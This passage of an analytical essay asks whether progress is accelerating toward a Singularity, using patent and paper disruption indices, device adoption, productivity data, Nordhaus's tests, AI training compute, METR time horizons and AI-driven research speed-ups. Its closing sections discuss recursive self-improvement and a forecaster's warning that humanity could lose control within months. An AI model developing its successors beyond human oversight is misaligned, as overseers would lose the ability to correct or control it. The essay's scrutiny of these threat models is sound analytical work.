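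The studies that don't use citations matter more. Bowen and colleagues analysed the text of US patents and found that their average disruptive potential had fallen to about a quarter of its peak by 2010, which missing references can't explain. Other studies measured how much new cars and mobile phones resemble earlier ones. For phones, each company's first products scored highest for novelty. This may be a problem similar to missing references, because a first product has few predecessors to resemble.

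The most relevant study for the 2000s is by Petersen and colleagues (2025), who examined 7.8 million papers from 1995 to 2015. After adjusting for changes in how researchers publish and cite, they found trends "at the level of noise". Wu and colleagues object that this period begins after the steepest decline, and that leaving out papers with fewer than ten references may bias the result. Their first objection is a good defence of a decline between 1945 and 1990, but in making it they also concede that much less happened around 2000, when the Singularity was supposedly approaching.

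Some fields moved the other way. Wu and colleagues list a study that found AI research became more disruptive after 2014, but also one that found AI patents became less disruptive over the past two decades.

In June 2026 the sociologists Larrègue and Gingras questioned whether the index measures innovation, in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*. They examined a paper in Science that had used the index to argue that older scientists produce less disruptive work. Using that paper's data, they ranked countries by the share of their articles with positive scores. Iraq came first with 57.5%, followed by Nigeria with 56%. India came 26th and China 66th.

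Larrègue and Gingras suggest that authors in small research systems may cite local work in place of the international literature, which raises a paper's disruption score without any breakthrough. A paper can also get a positive score from only three later papers, if two cite it but not its sources and one cites both. If Larrègue and Gingras are right, correcting the missing references won't settle whether science has slowed down. The steady number of highly disruptive papers would be no better evidence than the falling average score, because both come from the same index.

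## Productivity and the spread of new devices

Kurzweil cited the faster adoption of each new device as further evidence that progress as a whole was accelerating. By his figures, the telephone took about 50 years to reach a quarter of Americans, and the mobile phone took about seven. If the usefulness of technology was also growing at an accelerating rate, output per hour of work should have grown faster and faster.

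### When the count starts

Kurzweil wrote in 2001 that the time a paradigm shift takes was halving every decade. Even if his adoption times are right, they fell far more slowly than that. The telephone dates from 1876. Mobile phones reached a quarter of Americans in the late 1990s, so a seven-year adoption time must start around 1990. Between 1876 and 1990, the adoption time halved about once every 40 years. If it had halved every decade, a quarter of Americans would have had mobile phones within about a week.

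The figures also depend on where the count starts. The website for Kurzweil's 2005 book gave 35 years for the telephone and 13 for the mobile phone. It counted the mobile phone from 1983, when the first American cellular network opened to paying customers, but radio from 1897 and television from 1926, long before either had regular programmes for the public. The table below keeps the website's end dates and changes only the start dates.

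| Technology | Years on the website (start) | Years from first demonstration or limited service | Years from regular public service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone | 35 (1876) | 35 (1876) | 33 (1878) |
| Radio | 31 (1897) | 31 (1897) | 8 (1920) |
| Television | 26 (1926) | 26 (1926) | 11 (1941) |
| Mobile phone | 13 (1983) | 50 (1946) | 13 (1983) |
| World Wide Web | 7 (1991) | 29 (1969) | 7 (1991) |

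The mobile phone's 50 years are counted from 1946, when some motorists in St Louis had radio telephones, and the web's 29 years are counted from the Arpanet. The number of years falls steadily from one device to the next only with the website's mixture of starting dates. If every count starts with regular service, radio spread faster in the 1920s than the mobile phone did in the 1980s and 1990s, and only the telephone spread slowly.

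Measured adoption also depends on whether one counts households or people. In 1920 about 35% of American households had a telephone, but there was only one telephone for every eight people. A family could share one telephone, whereas each member wants their own mobile phone.

The early telephone companies also had to run a wire to every customer, and the first customers had hardly anyone to call. The first owner of a mobile phone could call every telephone in the country, and many early users of the web reached it with computers and telephone lines they already had. Kurzweil could fairly reply that this is an example of his law, because an older technology helped a newer one to spread. But this only explains the fast adoption of devices that can use existing networks, and gives no reason to expect new engines, buildings or medicines to spread faster.

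### Forty-five years from invention to adoption

*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) made a more systematic comparison. It used data from the last two centuries to estimate how long each of 15 technologies took to reach each of 166 countries after its invention. The technologies came from fields such as transport, telecommunications, health care and steel production, according to *Technology Adoption* (McCune, 2008), a short account of Comin and Hobijn's working paper.

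Few countries have reliable records of when a technology first arrived, so the two economists estimated the date from its later growth. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022), a follow-up paper by Comin and Martí Mestieri, illustrates the method with telephones. On a logarithmic chart, the number of telephone lines relative to GDP follows roughly the same curve in every country, but shifted sideways and up or down. If one country's curve lies 30 years to the right of another's, the telephone arrived there 30 years later. The vertical shift shows how heavily the country uses the technology.

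Comin and Hobijn estimated the average adoption lag at 45 years, revised from 47 in their 2008 working paper. They also found that countries had adopted newer technologies faster than older ones, which supports Kurzweil. But lags had been shortening throughout the two centuries they studied, starting long before digital devices, so the trend isn't a sign that something new was happening in the 2000s.

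Some of the shortening in adoption lags may also result from when the data end. A country that had not adopted a technology by then has no curve to measure, so a technology invented 20 years earlier can only show lags of under 20 years, even if the slowest countries eventually take much longer. Older technologies have had time to show lags of a century.

*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, which was mainly about why some countries are richer than others, found that differences in technology adoption account for at least 25% of the differences in income per head. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2018) found that the gap between rich and poor countries in how long new technologies took to arrive had narrowed, but the gap in how much people used them had widened. A record of arrival dates would show only the first of these trends.

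Artificial intelligence shows a similar gap between arrival and use. Analysts at UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users two months after OpenAI released it in November 2022. OpenAI counted 100 million weekly users in November 2023 and 800 million in October 2025. Over roughly the same two years, the share of American firms that told the Census Bureau they used AI rose only from about 4% to 9%. The Bureau then widened its question, which roughly doubled the reported share. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators*, American firms lead in adoption but expect to use AI little more than they already do.

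Anyone with a browser can try ChatGPT in a minute, but a firm has to decide which work to give it, check the results and change its procedures. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* reports that only about 13% of working-age adults used generative AI every day. Workers used it in 4.1% of all working hours in late 2024 and 5.7% by mid-2025. Even if it saved a fifth of the time in those hours, total working time would fall by only about 1%.

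### A boom that ended before the crash

Adoption should therefore be measured alongside results. *Is Technological Change Speeding Up?*, a 2013 article from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, compares possible measures of technological progress. Energy use per person ignores efficiency, since a driver uses more energy than a passenger on a fast train but isn't using more advanced technology. Computing power has little bearing on many other technologies. Patent counts partly reflect companies' legal tactics, a problem that also affects Huebner's figures. People also remember recent inventions best, which affects the milestone lists too.

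Economists usually start with output per hour, which covers the whole economy. ITIF objects that this measure combines industries where productivity is rising with others where it is falling, doesn't show why productivity changes, and misses improvements in quality. ITIF's article also objects that higher demand can raise prices and make output appear to grow. This objection is weaker because official figures adjust for price changes, though imperfectly.

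The article goes too far in calling the idea of exponentially accelerating innovation "utter nonsense", because exponential growth can be as slow as 2% a year. Its figures are more useful. It estimates that world productivity would have to reach eight times its recent rates to bring about the age of plenty that the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis expected within a generation.

The table shows how fast output per hour has grown in American businesses outside farming, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The economist Chad Syverson calculated the averages up to 2015 in a 2017 article in the Journal of Economic Perspectives. The last column starts from the average for 1974 to 1994 and doubles the growth rate every decade, following Econlib's reading of Kurzweil's claim.

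| Period | Actual growth per year | Growth per year if the rate doubled every decade |
|---|---|---|
| 1947–1973 | 2.7% | – |
| 1974–1994 | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| 1995–2004 | 2.8% | 4.4% |
| 2005–2015 | 1.3% | 9% |
| 2019–2025 | about 2% | 21% |

By 2004 the growth rate of productivity had nearly doubled, so it was reasonable to say then that productivity was accelerating. But the rate had only returned to its level in the 1950s and 1960s, and it then fell by more than half.

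In *Productivity and Potential Output Before, During, and After the Great Recession* (2014), John Fernald, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, showed that productivity growth had slowed several years before the 2008 financial crisis, too early for the crisis to be the cause. He also used figures for separate industries and states to rule out the bubble in housing and finance. The slowdown was in industries that produce information technology or use a lot of it, so he concluded that computers had brought nearly a decade of exceptional gains and that growth had then returned to normal.

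The rise in productivity growth resembles the record of DNA sequencing, where new machines produced one large improvement rather than a permanently faster trend. Ten years of growth at 2.8% a year instead of 1.5% leave output per hour about 14% higher, and that gain remains after growth returns to its old rate.

Kurzweil acknowledged in his 2024 book, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, that productivity growth as traditionally measured had slowed since the 1990s. He called this "one of the great economic mysteries of the past decade" (quoted in the Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited*).

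### Stagnation or delay

The economist Tyler Cowen argued in *The Great Stagnation* (2011) that Americans had picked the "low-hanging fruit" of growth. They had settled the free land, sent most bright children to school, and exploited the great inventions of the late 19th and early 20th centuries. He accepted that the internet was a real advance, but said that it employed few people and that much of what it offered was free.

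Robert Gordon developed the argument about inventions most fully in *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016). Between 1870 and 1970, Americans gained running water, electric light, cars and antibiotics. A household can stop carrying water from a well only once, so these changes cannot be repeated. Computers transformed communication and entertainment but left food, housing and transport much as they were. Gordon forecast that output per hour would grow by 1.2% a year between 2015 and 2040.

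Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee, both then at MIT, thought the main effects of computers were still to come. They argued in *Race Against the Machine* (2011) and *The Second Machine Age* (2014) that technology was changing faster than workers and firms could adjust. Their best precedent was electricity. Around 1900, electric motors supplied under 5% of the power in American factories. At first, owners replaced one big steam engine with one big motor and left the rest of the factory unchanged. The large gains came in the 1920s, after engineers gave each machine its own motor and rearranged factories around the flow of work.

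Brynjolfsson and the economists Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson later turned this into a model called the productivity J-curve. Suppose a firm's employees spend 90 hours making goods and 10 hours learning to use a new system. The statistics count 100 hours of work but only 90 hours' worth of output, so productivity seems to have fallen by 10%. When the firm begins to use what its employees learned, output rises without extra work, and measured productivity growth is too high.

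The three estimated that if the statistics had counted such hidden investment in computers and software, total factor productivity (output per unit of labour and capital combined) would have been 11.3% above the official level at the end of 2004 and 15.9% above it at the end of 2017. The difference between those figures, which matters for the slowdown, adds only about 0.3 percentage points a year to growth between the two dates, so the correction raises the level of productivity much more than its growth rate.

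Delay is a plausible explanation, but it is hard to refute unless someone says how long it should last. Brynjolfsson did set a date, betting Gordon that output per hour would grow by more than 1.8% a year on average from the start of 2020 to the end of 2029. Growth so far seems to have been slightly above that rate and well above Gordon's forecast. Yet Brynjolfsson could win even if growth is slower than it was from 1995 to 2004, so a win could show that pessimists were too gloomy without showing any lasting acceleration.

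In February 2026 Brynjolfsson said that the upturn in productivity had become visible. He estimated that American productivity had grown by about 2.7% in 2025, against an average of 1.4% over the past decade (Fortune, 2026). The government had just cut its figure for jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000, while the economy kept growing at a healthy pace. Brynjolfsson took this as a sign that firms were leaving the investment phase of the J-curve and starting to benefit from their investments.

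He may be right, but a single year is weak evidence. Output per hour is a ratio of two estimates that statisticians revise repeatedly, and this upturn depended partly on a revision. Even growth of 2.7% only matches the averages for 1947 to 1973 and 1995 to 2004.

### Do free services hide the growth?

Hal Varian, then Google's chief economist, argued that Silicon Valley was producing gains that nobody knew how to measure. GDP counts goods and services at the price people pay, so a free map on a phone adds hardly anything to GDP and may even reduce it if people stop buying paper maps and navigation devices.

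Bad measurement can explain the slowdown only if it got worse after 2005. If official figures missed one percentage point of growth in every period, the true rates would be 3.8% before 2005 and 2.3% afterwards, and the slowdown would be the same size. Free services are not new either, since radio and television stations broadcast free programmes for most of the 20th century.

Syverson calculated that without the productivity slowdown, American GDP in 2015 would have been about 17%, or $3 trillion, higher. For measurement errors to explain the slowdown, the statistics would have to be missing that much output. He found that published estimates of the internet's value to users, beyond what they paid, all fell far short of $3 trillion. Productivity growth had also slowed in dozens of other countries, but no more in those that used or produced more digital technology, which is hard to explain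 if the missing growth was digital.

David Byrne, Fernald and Marshall Reinsdorf reached a similar conclusion in a 2016 paper for the Brookings Institution. They found that official figures had understated improvements in computer hardware. But the United States made more of its own hardware before 2004, so the figures had understated growth more during the boom than after it. Correcting the error made the slowdown in output per hour larger.

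Brynjolfsson, Avinash Collis and Felix Eggers asked people directly, in experiments published in 2019, and found that the median participant would have wanted about $17,500 to give up search engines for a year. People would presumably also demand a great deal to give up running water, which GDP undervalued in the same way when it was new, so the enormous hidden gain that the experiments seem to show would not be unique to recent technology. A related paper estimated that counting the value of Facebook to its users would add between 0.05 and 0.11 percentage points a year to American growth. The slowdown was 1.5 percentage points, so it would take between 14 and 30 new services of that value to make up for it.

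Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, proposed a test that does not require estimating the value of free services. If computers were improving faster than the statistics showed, companies that bought them would produce more without a matching rise in measured inputs, so measured productivity would surge in industries outside information technology. Up to 2014, there was no broad surge. The test cannot detect gains that go straight to consumers, which Syverson and the experiments tried to estimate.

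### Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

That was one of six tests Nordhaus devised to find out whether computing was about to transform the economy. He defined an economic singularity as the time when growth passes 20% a year. This definition is closer to Kurzweil's sense of the word than to Vinge's, although Nordhaus assumed that machines able to replace human intelligence would cause it.

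His model starts from a standard equation for economic growth:

g(Y) = α · [g(A) + g(K)] + (1 − α) · g(L)

Here g is the yearly growth rate, Y is output, K is capital such as machines and software, A is the quality of that capital, and L is labour. The weight of capital in production, α, equals capital's share of income in a competitive economy. If α is 0.4, capital that improves by 10% a year adds four percentage points to yearly output growth.

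The outcome depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily producers switch to an input when it becomes cheaper. If it is below 1, producers spend a shrinking share of their money on the improving capital, so α falls towards zero and scarce labour limits growth however good computers become. If it is above 1, α rises towards 1, the economy comes to consist of machines that make more and better machines, and its growth rate rises without limit.

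In one simulation, Nordhaus assumed that capital improves by 10% a year, the number of workers stays the same and the elasticity is 1.25. Growth exploded after about 70 years. Wages did too, even though workers received an ever smaller share of income. Hanson pointed out in *Failed Singularity Model* that growth accelerates in this model although the rate of innovation never changes. Technological change could therefore lead to an economic singularity without accelerating.

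| Sign of an approaching singularity | Result for the United States | Time to the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between capital and labour above 1 | ambiguous, since estimates are close to 1 | – |
| Rising productivity growth | negative, with a peak in the 1950s and 1.0% a year from 2000 to 2014 | – |
| Rising share of income going to capital | positive | about a century |
| Capital growing ever faster than output | negative | – |
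| Information capital a rising share of all capital | positive | more than a century |
| Hidden productivity appearing outside information technology | negative | – |

Two of the six tests were positive, but Nordhaus called both results weak. Since 2000 capital's share of income had risen by nearly half a percentage point a year, to around 40%. In his simulation, growth passed 20% a year when the share passed 80%. At the recent pace, the share would reach that level around 2100, give or take 20 years. He warned that nobody fully understood why the share had risen, and some economists attributed much of the rise to housing or to errors in the data.

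He also tested demand, using 89 categories of consumer spending since 1929. Growth would speed up if people spent a rising share of their money on the goods whose prices were falling fastest. That share instead fell slightly, which lowered growth in total consumption by about 0.1 percentage points a year.

Nordhaus concluded that the singularity "is not near". The three negative results are good evidence that it had not begun by 2014. His projected dates are much less reliable, because he extended two slow trends at their past pace. If machines began to replace people quickly, those trends would speed up, and their past pace would no longer predict when the economy would reach the threshold.

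Nordhaus published the final version in 2021. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* has since built on his tests with 12 indicators, updated monthly. It kept three of his six tests: productivity growth, capital's share of income and the share of information capital. It dropped two because they are hard to measure regularly. It also dropped the ratio of capital to output, because machines that need no workers might eventually produce more output per unit of capital, which would lower it. If so, Nordhaus should not have counted a falling ratio as evidence against a singularity.

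The new indicators include electricity generation and interest rates, which should rise if people expect to become much richer and so see less reason to save. In the update of 1 July 2026, six of the 12 indicators were neutral, four gave mild evidence of a transformation and two gave strong evidence. The lab saw "no decisive evidence" overall. An undated edition of the tracker rated interest rates neutral and so had only three mild ratings. In that edition, Phil Trammell, a researcher at the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, wrote that macroeconomic data still gave little evidence of a rapid wave of automation.

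The two strong ratings went to capital's share of income and to the share of software and research in business assets. Both were continuing long upward trends. The lab rates the evidence strong if an indicator is above 95% of a range of simulated values around its 2010 level. A share that has kept rising at its old pace can pass this test, so a strong rating does not show acceleration.

Five months after Brynjolfsson announced the upturn, the tracker from the lab he directs showed no break in productivity growth from recent levels. Its readings for growth in output, output per hour and total factor productivity were all neutral.

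## AI since about 2010

Productivity figures cover hairdressing and farming as well as computing, so a transition that began in a few AI laboratories might not show up in them for years. Good and Vinge both expected machine intelligence to bring about the Singularity, and the growth of one quantity in AI changed around 2010. With hindsight, someone might take that change as the start of the Singularity.

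### Training compute before and after 2010

*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) estimates the training compute, or the number of arithmetic operations used in training, of 123 milestone AI systems from 1952 to 2022. It fits an exponential curve to each of three groups of these systems.

| Group | Systems | Training compute doubled every | Growth per year |
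|---|---|---|---|
| 1952 to 2010 | 19 | 21 months (17 to 29) | 1.5-fold |
| 2010 to 2022, regular models | 72 | 5.7 months (4 to 9) | 4.3-fold |
| Late 2015 to 2022, largest models | 16 | 9.9 months (8 to 17) | 2.3-fold |

Between 2010 and 2022, training compute grew about 40 million-fold at the pace of the regular models, compared with the about 110-fold growth it would have had at the old pace.

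The date of the change is approximate, because the trend line gets steeper without a jump and the later doubling time is nearly the same whether it is measured from 2010 or from 2012. The earlier trend is based on only 19 systems over 58 years. Still, the choice of systems matters less here than the choice of milestones does in Modis's lists, because each point records a number of operations rather than the gap between two chosen events.

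Studies of shorter periods had reached very different results. In 2018 Danny Hernandez and Dario Amodei, who now heads the AI company Anthropic, found from 15 systems that training computation had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. Three years later Alex Lyzhov argued that growth had stalled, because OpenAI's GPT-3, the largest model of 2020, had needed only 1.5 times as much computation as the largest of 2017. Sevilla and colleagues attribute the disagreement to a separate group of very large models, which began with the Go program AlphaGo in late 2015 and lay far above the existing trend. They sorted models into this group by intuition and justified the choice afterwards. They say they are not confident in the distinction, but the change around 2010 doesn't depend on it.

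Training compute has continued to grow at a similar rate since. *Training Compute of Frontier AI Models Grows by 4-5x per Year* (Sevilla, 2024) extended the data to May 2024. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, last updated in September 2025, shows 4.4-fold growth a year since 2010. For the largest language models alone, Epoch AI estimates about fivefold growth a year since 2020, with a range of four to six.

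Training compute therefore accelerated in the stricter sense once, around 2010, when its percentage growth rate rose. It has grown roughly exponentially since then. One exponential before about 2010 and a faster one after it fit the data well, without the need for a curve that reaches infinity.

### What paid for the growth

The change coincided with the rise of deep learning, which trains networks of many layers of simple units on large numbers of examples. Such networks usually improve with more units and more examples, so developers had a reason to buy more computation. Graphics processors suit this kind of arithmetic and provided it cheaply. In 2012 a network called AlexNet, trained on two graphics processors, won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and large companies soon took up deep learning with much bigger budgets.

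Budgets have probably mattered most. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, found that the cost of training the most compute-intensive models had risen 2.4-fold a year since 2016. If those models' computation grew 4.4-fold a year, then a dollar bought

4.4 / 2.4 ≈ 1.8

times as much each year. Spending would then account for about three fifths of the growth on a logarithmic scale. The figure of 1.8 is well above the improvement in graphics processors that Coyle and Hampton measured, partly because developers moved to specialised chips and less precise arithmetic.

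Spending on training runs can't grow 2.4-fold a year for very long. Starting from $1 billion, the cost of a run would equal the whole world's annual output after about 13 years. If spending stopped growing, the doubling time of training compute would lengthen from under six months to about 14 months, or to nearly four years if computation got cheaper only as fast as it did on Coyle and Hampton's graphics processors. The same limit applies to Kurzweil's argument about growing investment.

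Developers have also trained their models for longer. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2020 to longer runs. It describes runs of much more than a year as unlikely, because chips and methods improve so quickly that a developer who started later could finish with a better model. Without that third, growth would fall from 4.8-fold a year to about 2.8-fold. But the same page says that runs have lengthened 1.4-fold a year, which would leave growth at 3.4-fold.

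### Goertzel's ten years

In 2010 the AI researcher Ben Goertzel argued that the Singularity could come within ten years if people tried hard enough. It had not come by the end of 2020, but that doesn't strictly refute him, because he was describing what an all-out effort might achieve. One kind of effort did increase enormously. Training compute grew about two million-fold in those ten years, at the rate that Sevilla and colleagues found for regular models. The most compute-intensive model at the end of the decade was GPT-3, which could write fluent text but was nowhere near meeting Vinge's definition.

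Goertzel could reply that most of this money went into enlarging neural networks, while he wanted research on other designs for general intelligence. That may be true, but this defense makes the forecast very hard to test, because any failure can be blamed on the wrong kind of effort.

Vinge's July 2010 essay also shows how little of the later change people could see at the time. Training compute had only just begun to grow faster, and he did not list this among his signs. A claim in 2010 that AI had entered a new phase would have been partly right, but the evidence for it came later.

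### From computation to capability

Training compute is an input, and a model trained with a hundred times as much compute is not necessarily a hundred times as useful. Two measures are meant to capture what the models can do.

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results on many benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) into one score. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which uses data to December 2025, reports that the best score rose by about 15 points a year after April 2024, roughly 90% faster than before. In a September 2026 update, the recent rate was 14 points a year, so the pace seems to have been steady since April 2024.

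The second measure comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models. Skilled people first do a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and METR records how long each takes them. Models then attempt the same tasks. Their success can be described by a curve of the form

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the time a person needs, β says how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon, the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time. If h is 16 hours and β is 1, the model completes half of the 16-hour tasks and 80% of the four-hour ones. The model does not itself work for 16 hours, and may need only a fraction of that.

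METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* of January 2026 found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024. METR later lowered its values for recent models by up to 20%. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, gives the doubling time on METR's chart as four months.

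| Measure | Earlier growth | Later growth |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | doubled every 21 months until 2010 | doubled about every 6 months since |
| Capabilities index | about 8 points a year until April 2024 | 14 to 15 points a year since |
| 50% time horizon | doubled every 6 to 7 months, 2019 to 2025 | doubled every 3 to 4 months since 2024 |

All three measures accelerate in the loosest sense. Each measure's growth rate has also risen once, which is acceleration in the stricter sense, but one rise does not show that the rate keeps rising. A hyperbola might fit the time horizon about as well as two exponentials, because the faster period has lasted less than three years.

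A gain of 15 points on the index has no natural meaning. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, a November 2026 essay by the technology writer Ramez Naam, cites a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of the time horizon at 80% success. By this rule, 15 points a year is three doublings, or one every four months, which agrees with METR. This is only limited confirmation, because the rule comes from comparing the two measures on the same models. The rule does imply that steady gains on the index correspond to exponential growth of the horizon, and an index with a different scale could show the same progress as a curve rather than a straight line.

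The two measures of capability do not go back to 2010, so they cannot show whether anything changed then. Both show a break around 2024.

### Sixteen hours or sixteen minutes

METR considers time horizons above 16 hours unreliable on the tasks it was using in early 2026, because too few of those tasks are long. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) is its newest post. According to Newsroom America, it added open-ended tasks and much longer ones, for which METR had to estimate how long humans would take.

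Coding and mathematics suit reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error, because a program can check the answers. A choice of research direction is much harder to check. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies AI evaluation, was not surprised that the models fell short on open-ended work.

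Naam argues that the charts mislead even about AI research. He compared them with figures from inside the companies and calculated that models reach 80% success on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The capabilities index implies horizons 41 and 33 times as long. METR had already found that experts may finish tasks in their field up to ten times faster than generally skilled programmers, but this difference explains only part of the gap.

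A gap of 33 times is about five doublings, so if AI's performance on real work improved as fast as its performance on benchmarks, it would be less than two years behind. Naam replies that the gap has been growing, because the length of tasks that OpenAI's models could complete with 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October than the charts predicted.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, an update from November 2026, reports that the share of research tasks the company's agents completed on their own rose between March and October from 23% to 46% for tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks that take four to eight hours.

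The two accounts can both be right. METR's formula turns these percentages into rough time horizons, if one treats the two groups as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours:

| OpenAI's research tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

In this calculation β falls from 1.0 to about 0.66. The agents became much better at long tasks without becoming much more reliable on short ones. Growth is rapid and exponential if a 50% success rate is acceptable, but very small if 80% is required. The 80% figures are less well supported, because both groups of tasks are far longer than 16 minutes. As the agents improve, people may also give them harder tasks, which would hide some of the progress.

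Success also varied widely with the kind of work. OpenAI's agents completed 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% that involved launching them, and 25% that involved writing code to run finished models. A research project needs all of these, so the average success rate can rise quickly while people still have to do the slowest part.

### "The takeoff has started"

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in his June 2025 blog post *The Gentle Singularity*, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." His evidence was that AI could already do real cognitive work, that some scientists said they were two or three times as productive as before, and that AI tools would help people build better AI, which he called a "larval version of recursive self-improvement". Fortune (2025) reported a heated debate about the claim and suggested that new research might support it.

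A larval version proves little by itself, since engineers had used computers to design better computers for decades. A takeoff would require this effect to have become much stronger, and Altman gave no measurement of that.

He also wrote that exponential progress always looks vertical ahead and flat behind, "but it's one smooth curve". Kelly had made the same point against Kurzweil's "knee" in the curve, and it is an equally strong objection to June 2025 as a starting point. *The Gentle Singularity* is more persuasive as a claim that the causes of a Singularity were at work than as a claim about when it began. *Thanks For the Memos*, a hostile reply, mostly attacked its reassuring tone and said little about the date.

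Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, made a claim that is easier to test because it includes a date. He wrote in September that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly that summer, mainly because it had become better at building its own successors. He also wrote that recursive self-improvement, the mechanism Good described in 1965, "is starting to happen".

Amodei runs an AI company that was preparing to go public, so he had an interest in making the technology look powerful. But he used the claim to argue that companies should slow down, and it would be odd to invent a speed-up for that purpose.

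Evidence from the same month pointed to a milder effect. Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* found no sustained doubling of the company's pace due to AI. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that the card put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more. Also in September, Cunningham and colleagues concluded that the feedback from AI to AI research was not yet strong enough to sustain itself. Naam, who had only OpenAI's figures for January to July, judged that its agents' success on real research tasks had stayed flat.

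### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best evidence on Amodei's claim appeared two months later in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small team examined internal test results, including those of unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

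The press reported several figures from this work that measure different things. The table draws on Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) and Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

| Estimate | Speed relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | about 2 (1.3 to 3) |
| Anthropic's version of the capabilities index | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) |
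| The same index without the newest unreleased models | 1.7 |
| Other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| With models from other companies included | 1.4 |

The figure of 1.4 is the most relevant one for a claim about the world. Naam thinks that much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with its competitors, and a company can double its pace by catching up without speeding up progress at the frontier. METR also warned that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast.

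METR's tentative estimate is that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. If Anthropic's pace rose from 1 to 2, AI supplied 0.8 of the increase, and the pace without its help would have been 1.2. AI then made research

2 / 1.2 ≈ 1.7

times as fast. So the company's pace could double while the part due to AI remained below a doubling, and METR's report doesn't contradict the September system card as directly as it seems to.

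Anthropic's employees thought the effect was far larger. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that users of the best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as normal. METR treated these informal polls as very weak evidence. Even if the estimates were accurate, the overall speedup could be much smaller. By Amdahl's law, if AI made 45% of the work 12 times as fast and did not speed up the rest, the work as a whole would go only 1.7 times as fast.

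Sources also disagree about the cause of the acceleration. METR was confident that training compute had not begun to grow faster. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration. Both findings could be correct, since a company can also spend more on staff, data and experiments.

Outsiders can't determine how much of the speed-up AI caused, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that the details were commercially sensitive and would show others how to go faster. This is a real difficulty, but it leaves readers to trust METR's judgment on the central question.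 The faster rise on Anthropic's own index is much better established.

### Would the speed-up feed itself?

A Singularity of the kind Good described needs more than AI that speeds up research. It needs each improvement to cause a further one that is at least as large. Suppose that better AI makes research 10% faster, that this leads to AI that adds another 5%, then 2.5%, and so on. The total is

10% + 5% + 2.5% + … = 20%

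and the process dies out. If every step instead added 12% for each 10% in the step before, the sum would have no limit. The dividing line is a ratio of 1 between successive steps, and Cunningham and colleagues' conclusion amounts to saying that the ratio was still below it.

METR's factor of two compares one year with the period before, so it doesn't give the ratio. Estimating the feedback would require measuring how much the pace changes each time the models improve. METR thought AI's contribution had been growing, and it saw no major bottleneck that would stop further gains in the next 12 months. But its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the work, and it had little confidence in this conclusion.

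Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its successors without people, less than a year away. According to Omni's *Ny AI-rapport väcker skräck*, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which publishes AI forecasts, told readers he was very worried that humanity could lose control of its future within three to twelve months.

Such forecasts extrapolate from about one year of faster progress. In DNA sequencing, the most recent and fastest stretch of data gave by far the worst prediction. The comparison is imperfect because AI models help to design their successors, while sequencing machines don't. But people still led the work at Anthropic in October 2026, and METR found only some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

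AI models may be closer to the companies' own warning thresholds than this suggests. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

### What could stall the trend

Money could run short within a few years, for the reasons given above, and electricity and chips may do so sooner. In the largest models, Epoch AI attributes about 40% of the growth in training compute to larger numbers of chips. With total growth of 4.8-fold a year, this means that a leading run uses

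4.8^0.4 ≈ 1.9
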